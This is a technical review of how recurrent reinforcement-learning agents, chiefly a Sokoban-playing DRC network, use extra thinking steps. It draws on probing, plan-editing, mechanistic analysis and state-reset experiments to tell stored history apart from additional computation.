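| Dimitri & Yorick | 61 | 86.9% | 93.4% | 2 |
| Sokoban Jr. 1 | 60 | 85.0% | 85.0% | 0 |
| Simple sokoban | 61 | 55.7% | 62.3% | 16 |
| Microban | 155 | 31.0% | 31.6% | 64 |
| Xsokoban | 40 | 2.5% | 5.0% | 128 |
| Howard's 4th set | 32 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0 |

The agent's best result with thinking steps was better than its result without them in 11 of the 23 collections, though in Xsokoban it solved only one more level. In six collections, it solved no levels however long it was given to think. The table overstates the improvements a little because it reports the best of several settings, chosen after the results were known.

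That level, however, needed 128 thinking steps, far more than the six that work best on medium levels. Another level became solvable only at 32 or more. Extra steps can also make the agent fail, as on one level that it solved with 0 to 16 steps but not with 32 or more. Training never required the network to run for that long on an unchanged board, so there was little to stop its plan from drifting.

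A clearer limit appears in a series of zig-zag levels, where the agent has to take boxes from the left side of the board to targets on the right through vertical lanes. Adding lanes makes the route longer but introduces no new kind of difficulty. The agent solved these levels up to 15×15, with five lanes, and failed at every larger size. On the larger boards, it pushed the boxes through some of the lanes but did not find the rest of the route.

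A lack of ticks at the start doesn't seem to fully explain this failure. The agent keeps computing while it plays, and once it has moved a box through some lanes, the remaining route is shorter. If time were the only problem, we might expect it to finish the plan on the way. More likely, the network can't extend or hold a plan reliably over such a long path, or its recurrent state behaves differently on boards larger than those in training. The substitute read-out on large boards could also cause some of the errors.

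A longer computation can achieve more when it is designed to keep exploring, as explicit search is. Guez and colleagues trained a larger network, DRC(9,1), on medium levels and tested it on hard ones. It solved 80% of them in under 48 minutes of total computing time. A tree search guided by a small DRC solved 94%, but took ten hours.

### Stopping when the decision settles

Pacing gives an agent more computation but uses up moves. A policy could instead choose how many times to run its network before each move, without the game advancing. Two papers from 2026 present such policies. In the main experiments, these policies carry no recurrent state from one move to the next, so they don't use stored history.

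In theory, a policy that varies its amount of computation can need much less on average than one that always runs for the same time. Suppose one decision in a thousand needs 1,000 units of computation and the others need 10. A policy that can stop early uses about 11 units on average, while a policy with a fixed running time must use 1,000 on every decision to get them all right. Rusch and colleagues prove a theorem based on this idea. For a series of tasks with inputs of growing length n, they construct an optimal policy that stops early and whose average computation grows only in proportion to n. Every optimal policy with a fixed running time, and a program no longer than a set limit, needs more than n² units of computation for large n. Their proof adapts one by Ghugare and colleagues.

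Looped Actor, a looped transformer policy, keeps looping until its action probabilities settle. After each loop, it compares them with the previous ones using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It stops when the divergence falls below 0.001, or after 16 loops. With two possible moves, for example, a change from 60% and 40% to 62% and 38% would be small enough to stop, but one to 63% and 37% would not. The stopping rule adds no trainable parameters.

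Rusch and colleagues tested Looped Actor on 22 tasks: Boxoban, the sliding-vehicle puzzle Rush Hour, and the 20 OGBench tasks. On Boxoban, versions that always ran four or eight loops solved substantially fewer levels than the adaptive version, which chooses when to stop. A version that always ran 16 loops did about as well as the adaptive one, but the adaptive one stopped before the sixteenth loop more than 95% of the time and ran over 60% faster.

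The agent also used more loops in harder positions, but only in episodes that it solved. In those episodes, the average rose almost steadily from about six loops with one push remaining to more than ten with 19 remaining. In episodes that it failed, the number of loops had no meaningful relationship to difficulty. The stopping rule ends the loops once the choice of action settles, whether or not that choice is correct.

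Probes suggest that most of the extra computation goes into the next few moves. Rusch and colleagues trained the probes to predict the pushes in an optimal solution from the state after different numbers of loops. Between the first loop and the sixteenth, accuracy rose from 50% to 75% for the next push, from 30% to 45% for the fourth, and only from 27% to 30% for the sixteenth push. Without any looping, a probe on the encoded board got 27% for the next push, less than the 42% it could have scored by guessing among pushes that don't run into anything.

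Looped Actor also beat DRC(3,3) on Boxoban, but this result provides little evidence about whether carried state is useful. To compare only memoryless policies, Rusch and colleagues reset the DRC's state on every environment step, so it had only three ticks per move. They also trained for 100 million environment steps, a small fraction of what the original DRC agents received.

### Learning when to stop

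Looped Actor uses a stopping rule fixed in advance. In *Learning When to Think* (Salla and Stepputtis, 2026), the policy learns from reward when to stop. The method, Adaptive Internal Computation (AIC), applies a small network to an encoding of the current observation up to eight times. After each pass, one output proposes an action and another gives the probability of stopping. If that probability is 0.2 after the first pass and 0.6 after the second, the policy stops at the second with probability (1 − 0.2) × 0.6 = 0.48.

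Training treats the number of passes and the action as a single decision. If a move turns out better than expected, training makes both the move and the number of passes that produced it more likely in similar situations. A separate penalty on the expected number of passes discourages unnecessary computation. Pacing in the DRC involves a similar trade-off, but the penalty comes from the game.

On twelve tasks, including robot control, navigation and one language task, AIC used 3.3 passes on average. On four control and robotics tasks, it took 31% to 44% less time per decision than a policy that always made eight passes. Salla and Stepputtis also trained policies with fixed numbers of passes and compared AIC's reward with that of the best one on each task. AIC was ahead on seven tasks, tied on one and behind on four, but only three of the seven leads were statistically significant.

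More passes are not always better, even in these tasks. In RareEvent, a cube-stacking task with occasional misalignments, a single-pass policy scored 0.634 against AIC's 0.592. In FourRooms, a grid navigation task, eight passes worked best and AIC stopped too early. Salla and Stepputtis tried twenty settings of the training penalties in FourRooms, and AIC always did worse than a fixed policy with a similar average number of passes.

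An experiment tested whether AIC puts its computation where it matters by forcing a trained policy to stop after one pass on the decisions where it had used the most passes. On the nine tasks where AIC had beaten a fixed policy tuned for the same eight-pass limit, this lowered the reward by 0.089 on average. Cutting short an equal number of random decisions lowered it by 0.043. But the first group had used more passes, so cutting it short removed more computation. Removing the same total number of passes from both groups shrank the difference from 0.046 to 0.012. Most of the original difference therefore came from how much computation was removed rather than from which decisions lost it.

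In another experiment, the reward on PickCube, a task in which a robot arm has to pick up a cube, rose from 0.421 to 0.472 with learned stopping, but here too the gain could easily come from more computation. The policy without learned stopping always made one pass, while the policy with it averaged 3.6, and a separately trained policy that always made four passes reached 0.491. Salla and Stepputtis acknowledge that they have not fully separated the effect of learned stopping from that of more computation, and suggest shuffling the recorded numbers of passes between decisions while keeping the total the same.

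Learned stopping also depends on the policy's training data. In one experiment, new policies learned PickCube from fixed datasets collected by other policies. When a one-pass policy had collected the data, AIC learned to make only one pass. When an AIC policy had collected it, AIC averaged 3.3 passes and scored 0.487, compared with 0.352 for a one-pass policy trained on the same data. A policy may need to see examples where more computation leads to a better action before it learns to use extra passes.

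## What is the Sokoban network computing during the extra steps?

The DRC solves more levels when it gets extra thinking steps, but we can't tell from the solve rate what the network computes during them. If it uses them to plan, its recurrent state should contain a plan that improves from tick to tick, and editing that plan should change what the agent does. Researchers have checked both predictions with probes and have since traced part of the mechanism in the network's weights.

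### Reading a plan square by square

Bush and colleagues guessed that the DRC would store its plan as something more like a map than a list of moves, because its recurrent state keeps the layout of the board. For every square, they asked whether the agent would step onto it again, and if so from which direction, and whether the agent would push a box off it again, and if so which way. Each question has five possible answers: up, down, left, right and never. The correct answers depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers let it finish each level and then filled them in.

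They then trained linear probes to answer each question from the 32 numbers that one layer of the network holds for one square. They also trained linear probes on the raw board.

This baseline is especially important in a fully observed game, because a powerful enough probe could solve the level itself and appear to find a plan in any input that shows the board. A high score is therefore informative only if a similar probe fails without the network's activations. The comparison measures how much of the solution the network has made usable for a linear probe.

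Most squares have the answer "never", so a probe that always predicted "never" would be right most of the time. Bush and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, which is high only if a probe finds most of the squares with a given answer and is usually right when it predicts that answer. The table shows F1 scores averaged over the five answers.

| What the probe receives | Agent's next approach | Next box push |
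|---|---|---|
| Raw board, one square | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Raw board, 3×3 patch | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Network layer 1, one square | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Network layer 2, one square | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Network layer 3, one square | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Network layer 2, 3×3 patch | 0.89 | 0.95 |

A probe can usually predict which direction a box will move from a single square of the recurrent state, but hardly at all from the same square of the raw board. Reading a larger patch helps the raw-board probe a lot and the recurrent-state probe only a little, so the network has already gathered the relevant information from elsewhere on the board and stored the result at that square.

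The evidence for the list hypothesis was much weaker. Probes that received a layer's whole state, and had 64 times as many weights, predicted the agent's move a given number of steps ahead only slightly better than probes of the raw board. The plan seems to record where the agent will turn but not at which step.

### How the plan changes over fifteen ticks

To watch the plan form, Bush and colleagues gave the agent five thinking steps at the start of 1,000 episodes and applied the probes after each of the 15 ticks. The F1 scores for both questions rose over the ticks in all three layers.

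The scores compare the plan with what the agent later did, so they would also rise if the network were merely settling on a plan, good or bad. A set of hand-made levels provides a better test because the right first move is known. The agent starts next to a box, which is next to a target at the mouth of a corridor. Pushing the box onto that target looks attractive, but it seals off another box and target at the far end.

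The agent solved at least half of these levels without any thinking steps when the corridor had length 2. It needed two thinking steps to solve half at length 10 and three at length 14. The probes show that longer corridors take more steps because a planned path grows backward from the far end of the corridor, and when it reaches the entrance, the agent drops its plan to push the box there. The 12 extra squares between length 2 and length 14 require three more thinking steps, so the path seems to advance about four squares per thinking step, or slightly more than one per tick.

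The map-like plan doesn't depend on recurrence, since feedforward networks also build one over their layers. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) trained a probe for box directions on all the layers of a ResNet, and the probe reached an F1 score of 84.5% on medium levels. The ResNet's plan improved across the first few layers but not over successive environment steps, because the network recomputes it from scratch at each step. Bush and colleagues found a similar pattern in a deeper ResNet, where predictions of box pushes improved until about the tenth block and predictions of the agent's own path until about the sixteenth. Recurrence lets the DRC continue building its plan over ticks.

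Bush and colleagues also examined 50 versions of their agent saved during the first 50 million steps of training. Versions whose states gave higher probe scores solved more additional medium levels when given five thinking steps, as did versions whose plans improved more between the first tick and the fifteenth. This is weaker evidence than the corridor test, because many abilities improve together early in training, and two of them would correlate even if neither caused the other.

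### Editing the plan

A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues edited the plan to test whether it affects behaviour. A probe's weights for an answer such as "left" are a list of 32 numbers, and adding them to the state at a square pushes the plan for that square towards "left".

The researchers built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or long route, and another 200 in which one box could reach its target by a short or long route. Without edits, the agent took the short route. They marked every square of the short route as "never" and added the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the edits with vectors from untrained probes, scaled to a similar size.

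| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path, untrained probe | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, untrained probe | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random vectors used as a control succeeded surprisingly often, though their results varied enormously. Disturbing every square of the short way on every step is probably sometimes enough to drive the agent off it. The trained vectors did better in every case, but only modestly so for box routes in layer 1. Edits that left the short way alone worked less well, particularly for the agent's own path.

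Bush and colleagues also made 200 levels, similar to the corridor ones, that the agent could not solve without thinking time. Instead of giving it that time, they wrote part of the solution into its state: a step into the corridor, a push that moves the box out of the way, or both. With suitable layers and strengths, these edits let the agent solve levels it otherwise failed. Adding the missing part of the plan can therefore replace the ticks that would have produced it.

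### Plans fifty steps ahead

Hand-made levels tend to be simple. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) trained similar probes on a different DRC(3,3) while it played the hard Boxoban levels. The probes used the activations of all three layers at a square. The box-direction probe had an F1 score of 86.4% and predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. The probe for the agent's direction had an F1 score of 72.3%.

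They also edited the state more sparingly. Let s be the state at a square and p the probe's weights for the desired direction. The new state is

s′ = s + max(0, α − p·s) p / |p|²

which is the smallest change that raises the probe's score for that direction, p·s, to at least α. If the score is already high enough, nothing changes. They also set the scores for the other answers to zero.

With this method, the box-direction edit changed the move as intended 49.3% of the time on average. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that the edits often failed when the new move would obviously have trapped a box, so they also reported a best case, which counted a success if any of the three alternative directions worked. The best-case rate was 82.5%. For the agent-direction probe, the average was 7.1% and the best case was 20.7%.

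If each of three tries had an independent 49.3% chance of working, at least one would work 87% of the time. The jump to 82.5% in the best case therefore isn't evidence that trapped boxes caused the failures, though they may have. The average better measures how reliably a single edit works, and it still shows that box directions have a large effect on what the agent does.

When the researchers forced a poor plan on the network and then stopped, in most cases it worked out a better one and followed that, as we would expect if the network carries its plan over from one step to the next.

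The same probe gives some insight into pacing, where the agent walks in circles before touching a box. On hard levels, the plan had an F1 score of 51% when a cycle began, compared with 68% at the same time step in episodes without a cycle. During cycles, the F1 score rose by 0.96 points per step and the plan grew by 2.03 squares per step, compared with 0.60 points and 1.37 squares otherwise. So the agent tends to pace when its plan is poor, and the plan improves while it paces. The faster improvement doesn't prove that pacing speeds up planning, because a plan that starts out worse has more room to improve, and the comparison matched the time step but not the quality of the plan.

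### How a path grows

Probes can locate a plan without explaining how the network builds it. To find out, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied the same network's weights in *Interpreting learned search*. They classed 59 of the 96 channels in its three layers as path channels, which hold the plan. Of these, 20 hold the directions in which boxes will move, 10 hold the agent's directions, and 29 combine several directions. Another eight channels mark targets, boxes or the agent, eight hold the agent's next move, and the remaining 21 are unlabeled.

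A path begins with the encoder. Because the encoder has no nonlinear steps, the researchers could merge it with the next set of weights into a single 9×9 filter from the picture to a channel. In a channel for rightward box moves, such filters activate squares to the right of a box and to the left of a target. These activations mark possible short segments at the start and end of a route. Similar filters start paths at the agent.

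Other convolution weights, which the researchers call plan-extension kernels, then lengthen these pieces. If the rightward channel is active at one square, a forward kernel activates the next square to the right, and a backward kernel activates the one to the left. Other kernels produce turns by passing activity from one direction's channel to another's. These kernels are weaker, so paths tend to go straight until a wall or target stops them by adding negative input at the square where the path should end.

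Once a box has a route, kernels copy it to the agent's channels, shifted by one square because the agent has to stand behind the box to push it. The agent's channels also build the path to the box. Another group of channels picks out the move at the agent's current square, and the network's final layers turn it into an action. After each move, the encoder registers the new position and cancels the part of the plan the agent has just carried out.

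Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) checked their labels by editing the channels directly and counting an edit as a success if the agent took any of the alternative actions. Edits to the next-move channels succeeded about 99% of the time. Edits to the box channels succeeded 86.3% of the time, slightly above the earlier probe's best case of 82.5%. Edits to the agent channels succeeded 53.2% of the time, well above the probe's 20.7%. That rate is still low, partly because the agent channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box.

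### Two equally good paths

In one hand-made level, a box can reach its target equally well by moving down and then right or right and then down. The researchers tracked both routes over the network's first eight ticks.

By the second tick, the encoder has made parts of both routes visible. At the box's own square, the "down" and "right" channels are about equally active. The kernels then extend both routes from the box and from the target, adding turns where needed. By the sixth tick, the "down" channel dominates at the box's square. Extension continues until the eighth tick, and the other route fades.

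The choice comes from weights that make the channels for different directions suppress each other at the same square. The researchers call this a winner-takes-all mechanism. Here is a simplified version with made-up weights:

down ← 1.5 × down − 0.5 × right

right ← 1.4 × right − 0.5 × down

Both updates use the old values. The only asymmetry is that "down" reinforces itself slightly more.

| Updates | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
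|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Right | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.16 |

A small difference grows because the stronger channel suppresses the weaker one more than the weaker one suppresses it. The real network also passes its activations through functions that limit their size. In its weights too, "down" reinforces itself more than "right" does, which breaks the tie. When the researchers set the weights between the two channels to zero, both routes stayed active.

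The mechanism acts only on channels for moves in the near future. Separate long-term channels can hold a later move through the same square without the two moves suppressing each other.

### Dead ends and long routes

The kernels that extend a path can also erase one. In a 20×20 level designed to show this, a path grew backward from the target to a junction, where it could go straight or turn. It went straight, turned at a wall and then ran into another wall. That wall produced a strong negative activation, which the kernels carried back along the path just as they had carried the positive activation. The branch weakened until the path that turned at the junction replaced it and joined the one growing from the box.

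When the researchers forced the activation at the second wall to be positive, the bad branch survived and the plan ran through the wall. They repeated this test on 512 levels, in cases where part of a plan had suddenly faded next to a square with negative activation. Making that activation positive prevented the fading 85.1% of the time in long-term channels and 48.9% in short-term ones. Short-term channels also receive negative activation from the competition between directions, which may explain their lower rate.

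On large boards, path activations also died out after about 10 to 15 squares, probably because training on small boards never required longer paths. This helps explain why the network fails the larger zig-zag levels, since more ticks can't extend a path that fades as fast as it grows. Multiplying the weights that update and maintain the state by 1.2 let the network solve these levels up to 25×25 instead of 15×15. With a factor of 1.4, however, the plan on one large level got stuck in a loop and other activations changed chaotically.

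### Is this search?

Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) define search as generating several partial or complete plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value. They concluded, with low confidence, that the DRC does not search by this definition. They saw it revise plans but found no sign that it held several at once or compared their values.

They had looked for such values with probes trained to predict the network's own estimate of future reward. A probe on a whole layer's state explained at least 97.7% of the variation in that estimate. Probes on single squares explained 41% to 79%, and the researchers found no sign that squares on different candidate routes carried different values. Averaging the state over the board recovered nearly all of the whole-layer result, so the estimate may depend mostly on how many squares the agent still has to cross. They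 also cited the weak link between thinking steps and the work A\* needed, though this doesn't rule out a different kind of search.

Bush and colleagues instead interpreted their evidence as parallel bidirectional search, because they saw several plans at a time grow forward from boxes and backward from targets. They also showed cases where the agent first planned to send two boxes to one target and then redirected one of them. These are selected examples, and they don't show whether the network compared the alternatives or just repaired a conflict.

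The 2025 paper, which shares four authors with the 2024 one, argues with qualifications that the network is searching. It treats the extension kernels as a transition model, or a model of what each move leads to, because they mostly add squares that a box or the agent could reach next. It treats the strength of a path's activation as a value, because strength spreads along the path, falls when the path hits a wall and determines which path survives. The paper also calls the network a mesa-optimiser, meaning a learned system that itself pursues a goal by internal reasoning.

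In the two-path level, the network clearly holds two candidate routes for a while and then selects one, which answers one of the earlier doubts. If it chooses by local strength, the failure to find values is also less puzzling, because a probe trained to predict total future reward would not necessarily detect local strength.

But strength differs from a value based on reward, which would favor the shorter route because each step carries a penalty. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) tested whether the network does the same by starting it with two partial routes for the same box, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When each route had two squares left to complete, the network chose the longer one. When the longer route had three left and the shorter one had two, it chose the shorter one. The network seems to favor whichever route connects first or arrives with the strongest activation. In normal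 play it usually chooses short routes because they take fewer updates to complete.

When Bush and colleagues blocked their agent's planned route by adding a wall partway through an episode, the agent found another route in all five of their examples. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, it switched in three examples and kept the longer route in two. This fits the account above, because a wall across the plan produces a negative signal, while a new shortcut leaves the existing plan intact, and a completed route may suppress competing routes before they can connect.

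The network can therefore fairly be said to search for a single box's route, if the route's "value" can mean roughly that it has connected and isn't blocked. There is much less evidence that the network compares solutions to a whole level. It handles each box separately and has no single representation of how the board would look after a series of pushes, which an ordinary search program would use to notice that one box will block another.

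Thinking time often seems to help by changing the order in which the agent moves the boxes. The reverse-engineered mechanism explains how extra ticks lengthen, prune and settle routes, and the corridor levels show how a longer route can sometimes reveal a bad first push. But Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) can't yet explain how the network decides when to switch from one box to another, or why moving an obstacle or the agent by one square sometimes changes the plan.

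The 21 unlabelled channels, the least understood part of the network, may do some of the computation during the extra steps, because the paper reports that they appear to be used more on difficult levels, where thinking time helps most. The paper is inconsistent about how much these channels matter. It calls them "not very useful" in its list of channels, but reports in the main text that unlabelled channels are sometimes important.

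## Which experiments tell stored history from extra computation?

To find out whether the Sokoban network could work its plan out again from the board, researchers have to remove or replace the recurrent state, or let the network run for longer, and measure how well the agent then acts. They can also read a plan from the network and edit it, but this doesn't answer that question.

These experiments should give different results for the Sokoban agent and for an agent in the maze with the red or green light. Such mazes are a common memory test. In the Passive T-Maze used in *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (2026), for example, after the first step the agent observes only its previous action, its previous reward, and a flag that marks the junction.

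### Erasing the state

A state reset replaces the recurrent state with values that contain little or no information about the past. If the agent does as well as before, it wasn't relying on the carried state. If it does worse, it could have been relying on that state for a fact, a plan or just values in their usual range.

The simplest replacement for the recurrent state is all zeros. Many agents start each episode with a zero state, so the network has processed one in training, but only with opening observations. Later in an episode, zeros can be far outside the normal range. Suppose one unit stays between 0.7 and 0.9 during normal play, and the next layer multiplies it by 10 and subtracts 8. The result is normally between −1 and 1, but setting the unit to 0 makes it −8. The agent could then fail badly even if the unit held nothing useful.

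For this reason, Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019), in *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, instead held each trained agent's LSTM state at its average from normal operation. Each agent controlled one of two simulated robot arms, Fetch or Jaco, and had to reach a target seen through a camera. Some agents also received readings of the arm's own position. Half the agents had trained with domain randomisation, which here meant varying the scene's colours and textures so that the agent would cope better with unfamiliar ones. The table gives success rates with the simulator's standard colours.

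| Robot and inputs | Randomised training | Normal state | State held at average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch, camera only | No | 100.0% | 98.8% |
| Fetch, camera and arm position | No | 100.0% | 99.0% |
| Fetch, camera only | Yes | 98.3% | 65.8% |
| Fetch, camera and arm position | Yes | 99.7% | 83.8% |
| Jaco, camera only | No | 99.5% | 91.9% |
| Jaco, camera and arm position | No | 99.5% | 94.3% |
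| Jaco, camera only | Yes | 65.0% | 42.2% |
| Jaco, camera and arm position | Yes | 99.1% | 74.6% |

The reset had a slight effect on agents trained without randomisation but a large effect on those trained with it. Dai and colleagues conclude that recurrent processing may be unnecessary for these tasks without randomisation but is useful with it.

The reset doesn't show what the randomised agents used their state for. They may have stored history, combining several images because each one was a less reliable guide to where things were. They may instead have needed extra computation to make sense of a single image. Or their states may vary more, which would make an average a worse substitute.

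Another experiment by Dai and colleagues slightly favours the idea that the agents combined images. For nearly all agents, resetting the recurrent layer's weights to their random starting values hardly reduced success. A random recurrent layer can still blend recent inputs, but it is unlikely to carry out a useful multi-step computation by chance.

Replacing the state with an average can also produce an unnatural state. The small network with the update h ← tanh(2h + x) recorded a red flash as a state near 0.96 and a green flash as one near −0.96, so the average over equal numbers of red and green episodes is 0. Setting the state to 0 erases the colour, but the network never normally settles there. With both lights off, it would then stay at 0, since tanh(0) = 0.

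Experimenters can stay closer to normal operation by rebuilding the state from recent observations. In *Quantifying Memory Use in Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Range*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rus and Rusch (2025) rebuilt it at every step from only the last m observations, with m between 1 and 64. In their Copy-k task, the agent must output the observation from k steps earlier. The agent's performance recovered at a window of about k + 1 observations, the smallest that includes the one it needs.

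Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also tested CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart and each observation shows nearly everything relevant. Agents still did worse when limited to a window of one observation. The researchers think this is probably because the agents had trained with a full history and had come to use the previous observation as well. So a reset can harm an agent even on a task that hardly requires memory.

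Changing the window size also changes how much history the network receives and how many updates it makes, because a window of eight observations gives it eight updates. It would be better to compare the last eight observations with eight copies of the latest one. Both windows would give the network eight updates, so any difference in performance would have to come from their contents.

*MemJev* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to estimate how much of a reset's effect comes from putting the network in an unfamiliar situation. Its model chooses subgoals for a robot arm in tasks where important events are no longer visible. In one task, a cube is hidden under one of several identical cups, which are then shuffled. The model's recurrent state takes in every frame, while its attention covers only the last eight.

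When Park and colleagues cleared the state before every decision and rebuilt it from the last eight frames, average success fell from 57.3% to 26.8%. A version trained from the start without recurrent memory reached 38.2%. So about 19 of the 30.5 points lost in the reset reflect what memory adds, and about 11 come from removing it from a model trained with it. On counting tasks, the reset lowered success by 51 points, and half of that drop came from this mismatch between training and testing. A reset can therefore substantially overstate how much a task depends on memory, even when the task clearly requires it.

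### Replacing the plan in Sokoban

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues used a more careful reset to find out which parts of the Sokoban network's state hold long-term content. They call it a single-step cache ablation. To build the replacement, they ran the network on the previous board for one environment step, starting from a state of zeros:

s_replacement = F(0, o_previous)

Here F stands for the three ticks of one step. The researchers copied the result into a chosen group of channels and left the other channels unchanged.

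The replacement avoids some of the problems with zeros and averages because the network could produce this state on the first step of a level. It also includes one step of computation on a board that is almost up to date. It contains nothing that took more than one step to compute or that came from an earlier frame. The table shows the effect on the solve rate.

| Channels replaced | Fall in solve rate |
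|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| A random 37 of the path channels | 41.3% |
| All 37 other channels | 10.5% |

The random group is an important control because there are more path channels than other channels, so replacing all of them could do more damage simply by changing more of the network. But when 37 channels were replaced in each case, replacing path channels still did about four times as much damage. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) reasonably conclude that the computations essential for long-term planning take place mostly in the path channels. The other channels also hold something useful, since replacing them lowered the solve rate.

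This ablation alone can't distinguish stored history from a carried-over result. Suppose an agent in the maze kept the colour of the light in a few channels. The same ablation would make this agent fail too, because one step of processing on the previous picture, which shows only the corridor, would not recover the colour. We know that the Sokoban network's path channels hold a carried-over result because the board shows everything relevant and the channels predict future moves. The ablation also shows that the agent depends on what those channels have kept from earlier steps.

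A reset would probably cause a smaller fall on ordinary levels, because the experiment used medium levels, whose selection favours agents with carried state.

Mixing old and new channels can also create contradictions. For example, the path channels may contain the start of one plan while the next-move channels still reflect another. An agent that rebuilds its plan on every step may also lose its commitment to one of two equally good routes. It could go right on one step and back left on the next until time runs out, even though it never lacked information.

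Experimenters could learn more by running the network on the previous board for two, five or ten steps, instead of one, to create the replacement. If the solve rate returned towards normal with more steps, the missing content would have to be something the network can compute from a single board, unlike the colour of the light, which no number of steps would restore.

### Showing the same picture again

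Thinking steps repeat the current observation, which gives the network more time to process it while leaving the state intact. If useful computation remains, the agent should act better afterwards, as the Sokoban agent does on some medium levels. An agent whose only difficulty is remembering a colour should gain nothing. But repeating an observation can also improve an agent's actions for reasons that have little to do with solving the problem.

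One of these is that the state may need time to reach its normal range. This problem arose in training R2D2, an Atari agent that learns from stored sequences of play. A sequence can begin in the middle of a game, so the recurrent network needs a starting state. Kapturowski, Ostrovski and colleagues studied how to choose that state in *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*.

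Liu, Gu and Liu (2019), in *Reinforcement learning with world model*, summarise the options for handling the recurrent state in training. Training can start from zeros, replay whole episodes, or use the state the network had when it originally played that part of the game. It can also include a "burn-in" period, in which the network runs through the first part of the sequence only to produce a reasonable state, and learns only from the rest. Burn-in prevents harmful weight changes caused by the very inaccurate outputs just after a start from zeros. Clark and colleagues point out that the saved state becomes less accurate as training changes the network that produced it.

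The same warm-up effect could make thinking steps look like planning. Take the update h ← 0.5h + x again, with an input of 1, and suppose the policy estimates the input as half of h. In normal operation h is close to 2, so the estimate is right. Starting from zero, h is 1 after one update, which gives an estimate of 0.5. After four updates h is 1.875 and the estimate is about 0.94. The extra updates improve the estimate without computing anything new about the input, because h already equals the input after the first update and later updates only change its scale.

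Warm-up probably doesn't explain the gains in Sokoban. The DRC began every training level from its usual starting state, so it had plenty of opportunity to learn to act from that state. Levels with longer corridors also needed more thinking steps, whereas warm-up should take about the same time on any level. Thinking steps also replaced most cycles in the middle of episodes, when the state had already been in use for a while.

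For other agents, experimenters could test warm-up by showing an unrelated picture several times and then switching to the real one. If the agent only needed to reach its normal range, the unrelated picture should help about as much as the real one. Leftover computation from the unrelated picture may interfere, so the comparison works best with several different warm-up pictures.

Repetition can also help by averaging out noise. If each observation contains fresh noise, several observations of an unchanged scene provide new evidence, and the agent is using stored history. To prevent this, the experimenter has to repeat the identical frame, including its noise.

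Even then, the agent may treat the copies as independent. With the sensor that is right 80% of the time, an agent that counts one reading three times reaches odds of 64 to 1 instead of 4 to 1, although the second and third copies add no information. If the agent is too cautious and acts only when the odds exceed 50 to 1, repeating the reading could improve its score. The Boxoban pictures contain no noise, so this isn't a concern there.

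An agent may also count elapsed time, and its count will include the repeated frames. In Pardo and colleagues' task, where the best plan is to jump at the last moment, ten extra copies of one frame would make an agent that counts steps jump too early. Boxoban has a hidden time limit, so a counter in the DRC's state could affect its moves too. Experimenters can rule this out by training the agent with a visible clock and stopping the clock during thinking steps.

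Finally, an unchanged picture can be misleading. In Pong, several identical frames suggest that the ball has stopped. In Sokoban, the board normally stays the same after a move only if the player has walked into a wall or tried to push a box that can't move. On a thinking step, the DRC might therefore respond as if its chosen move had failed, and try another. This could help on some levels by chance, but there is no obvious reason it would help more when the solution is longer.

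If none of these effects explains a gain, extra computation on the current picture helped the agent. Its state may also hold history, because repetition doesn't remove it. If there is no gain, the network may already have finished its computation, or the extra ticks may have added nothing it could use.

### Swapping the states of two histories

Resetting the recurrent state replaces it with an artificial one. Swapping in the state from another episode avoids this, and works best when both episodes have reached the same picture. The definitions of stored history and carried-over results suggest the following design.

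The experimenter finds two histories of equal length, A and B, that end in the same observation. They save the recurrent state at the end of each, then let the agent continue from that observation, once with each state. Both states come from real episodes and fit the current observation. Any difference in what the agent does next must come from the state, and it can't come from a count of elapsed time because the histories are equally long.

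In the maze, one history begins with a red light and the other with a green light, and both end at the same fork. An agent that has stored the colour will turn the way the state donated from the other history indicates, so if it normally succeeds every time, it will now fail every time. This is much stronger evidence of stored history than the 50% success rate we would expect after a reset. An unfamiliar state might also disrupt the agent enough to reduce its success rate to 50%, but we would have no reason to expect consistently wrong turns.

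Sokoban has many suitable pairs because different move orders can lead to the same board. On open floor, the agent can go right and then down, or down and then right. It can also push two boxes in either order if they don't interfere with each other. Whichever state the agent receives should contain a plan for the current board. The two plans may differ, so the agent may take another route, but it should solve about as many levels as before.

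The experiment therefore has to measure success as well as changes in the agent's actions, because from the actions alone, a switch between two equally good routes would look the same as a forgotten colour. It should also swap in both directions. If one history had given the agent a better plan than the other, one run should gain about as much as the other loses, but in the maze both runs lose.

The main difficulty is finding two histories that the agent produces by itself. An agent that always goes right and then down will never take the other route unless forced. Forcing it may leave plans in its state that conflict with where it has gone, so the state may again be unusual. Several thinking steps before the swap could give the agent time to adjust.

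In a related experiment, Wang and colleagues recorded episodes, then shuffled the first few observations and kept the later ones in their original order. In fully observed games, the shuffling changed the agents' relative estimates of the available actions and the action they rated highest, well after the shuffled part. Each frame was an ordinary one, so the change must have come through memory and not from how the network processes a strange image.

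These results show that an unusual history can disturb an agent for a long time even when the current frame contains everything it needs. They don't show that the agents store useful facts in normal play, because a shuffled episode is usually one that could never happen. Both histories in a swap should therefore be realistic.

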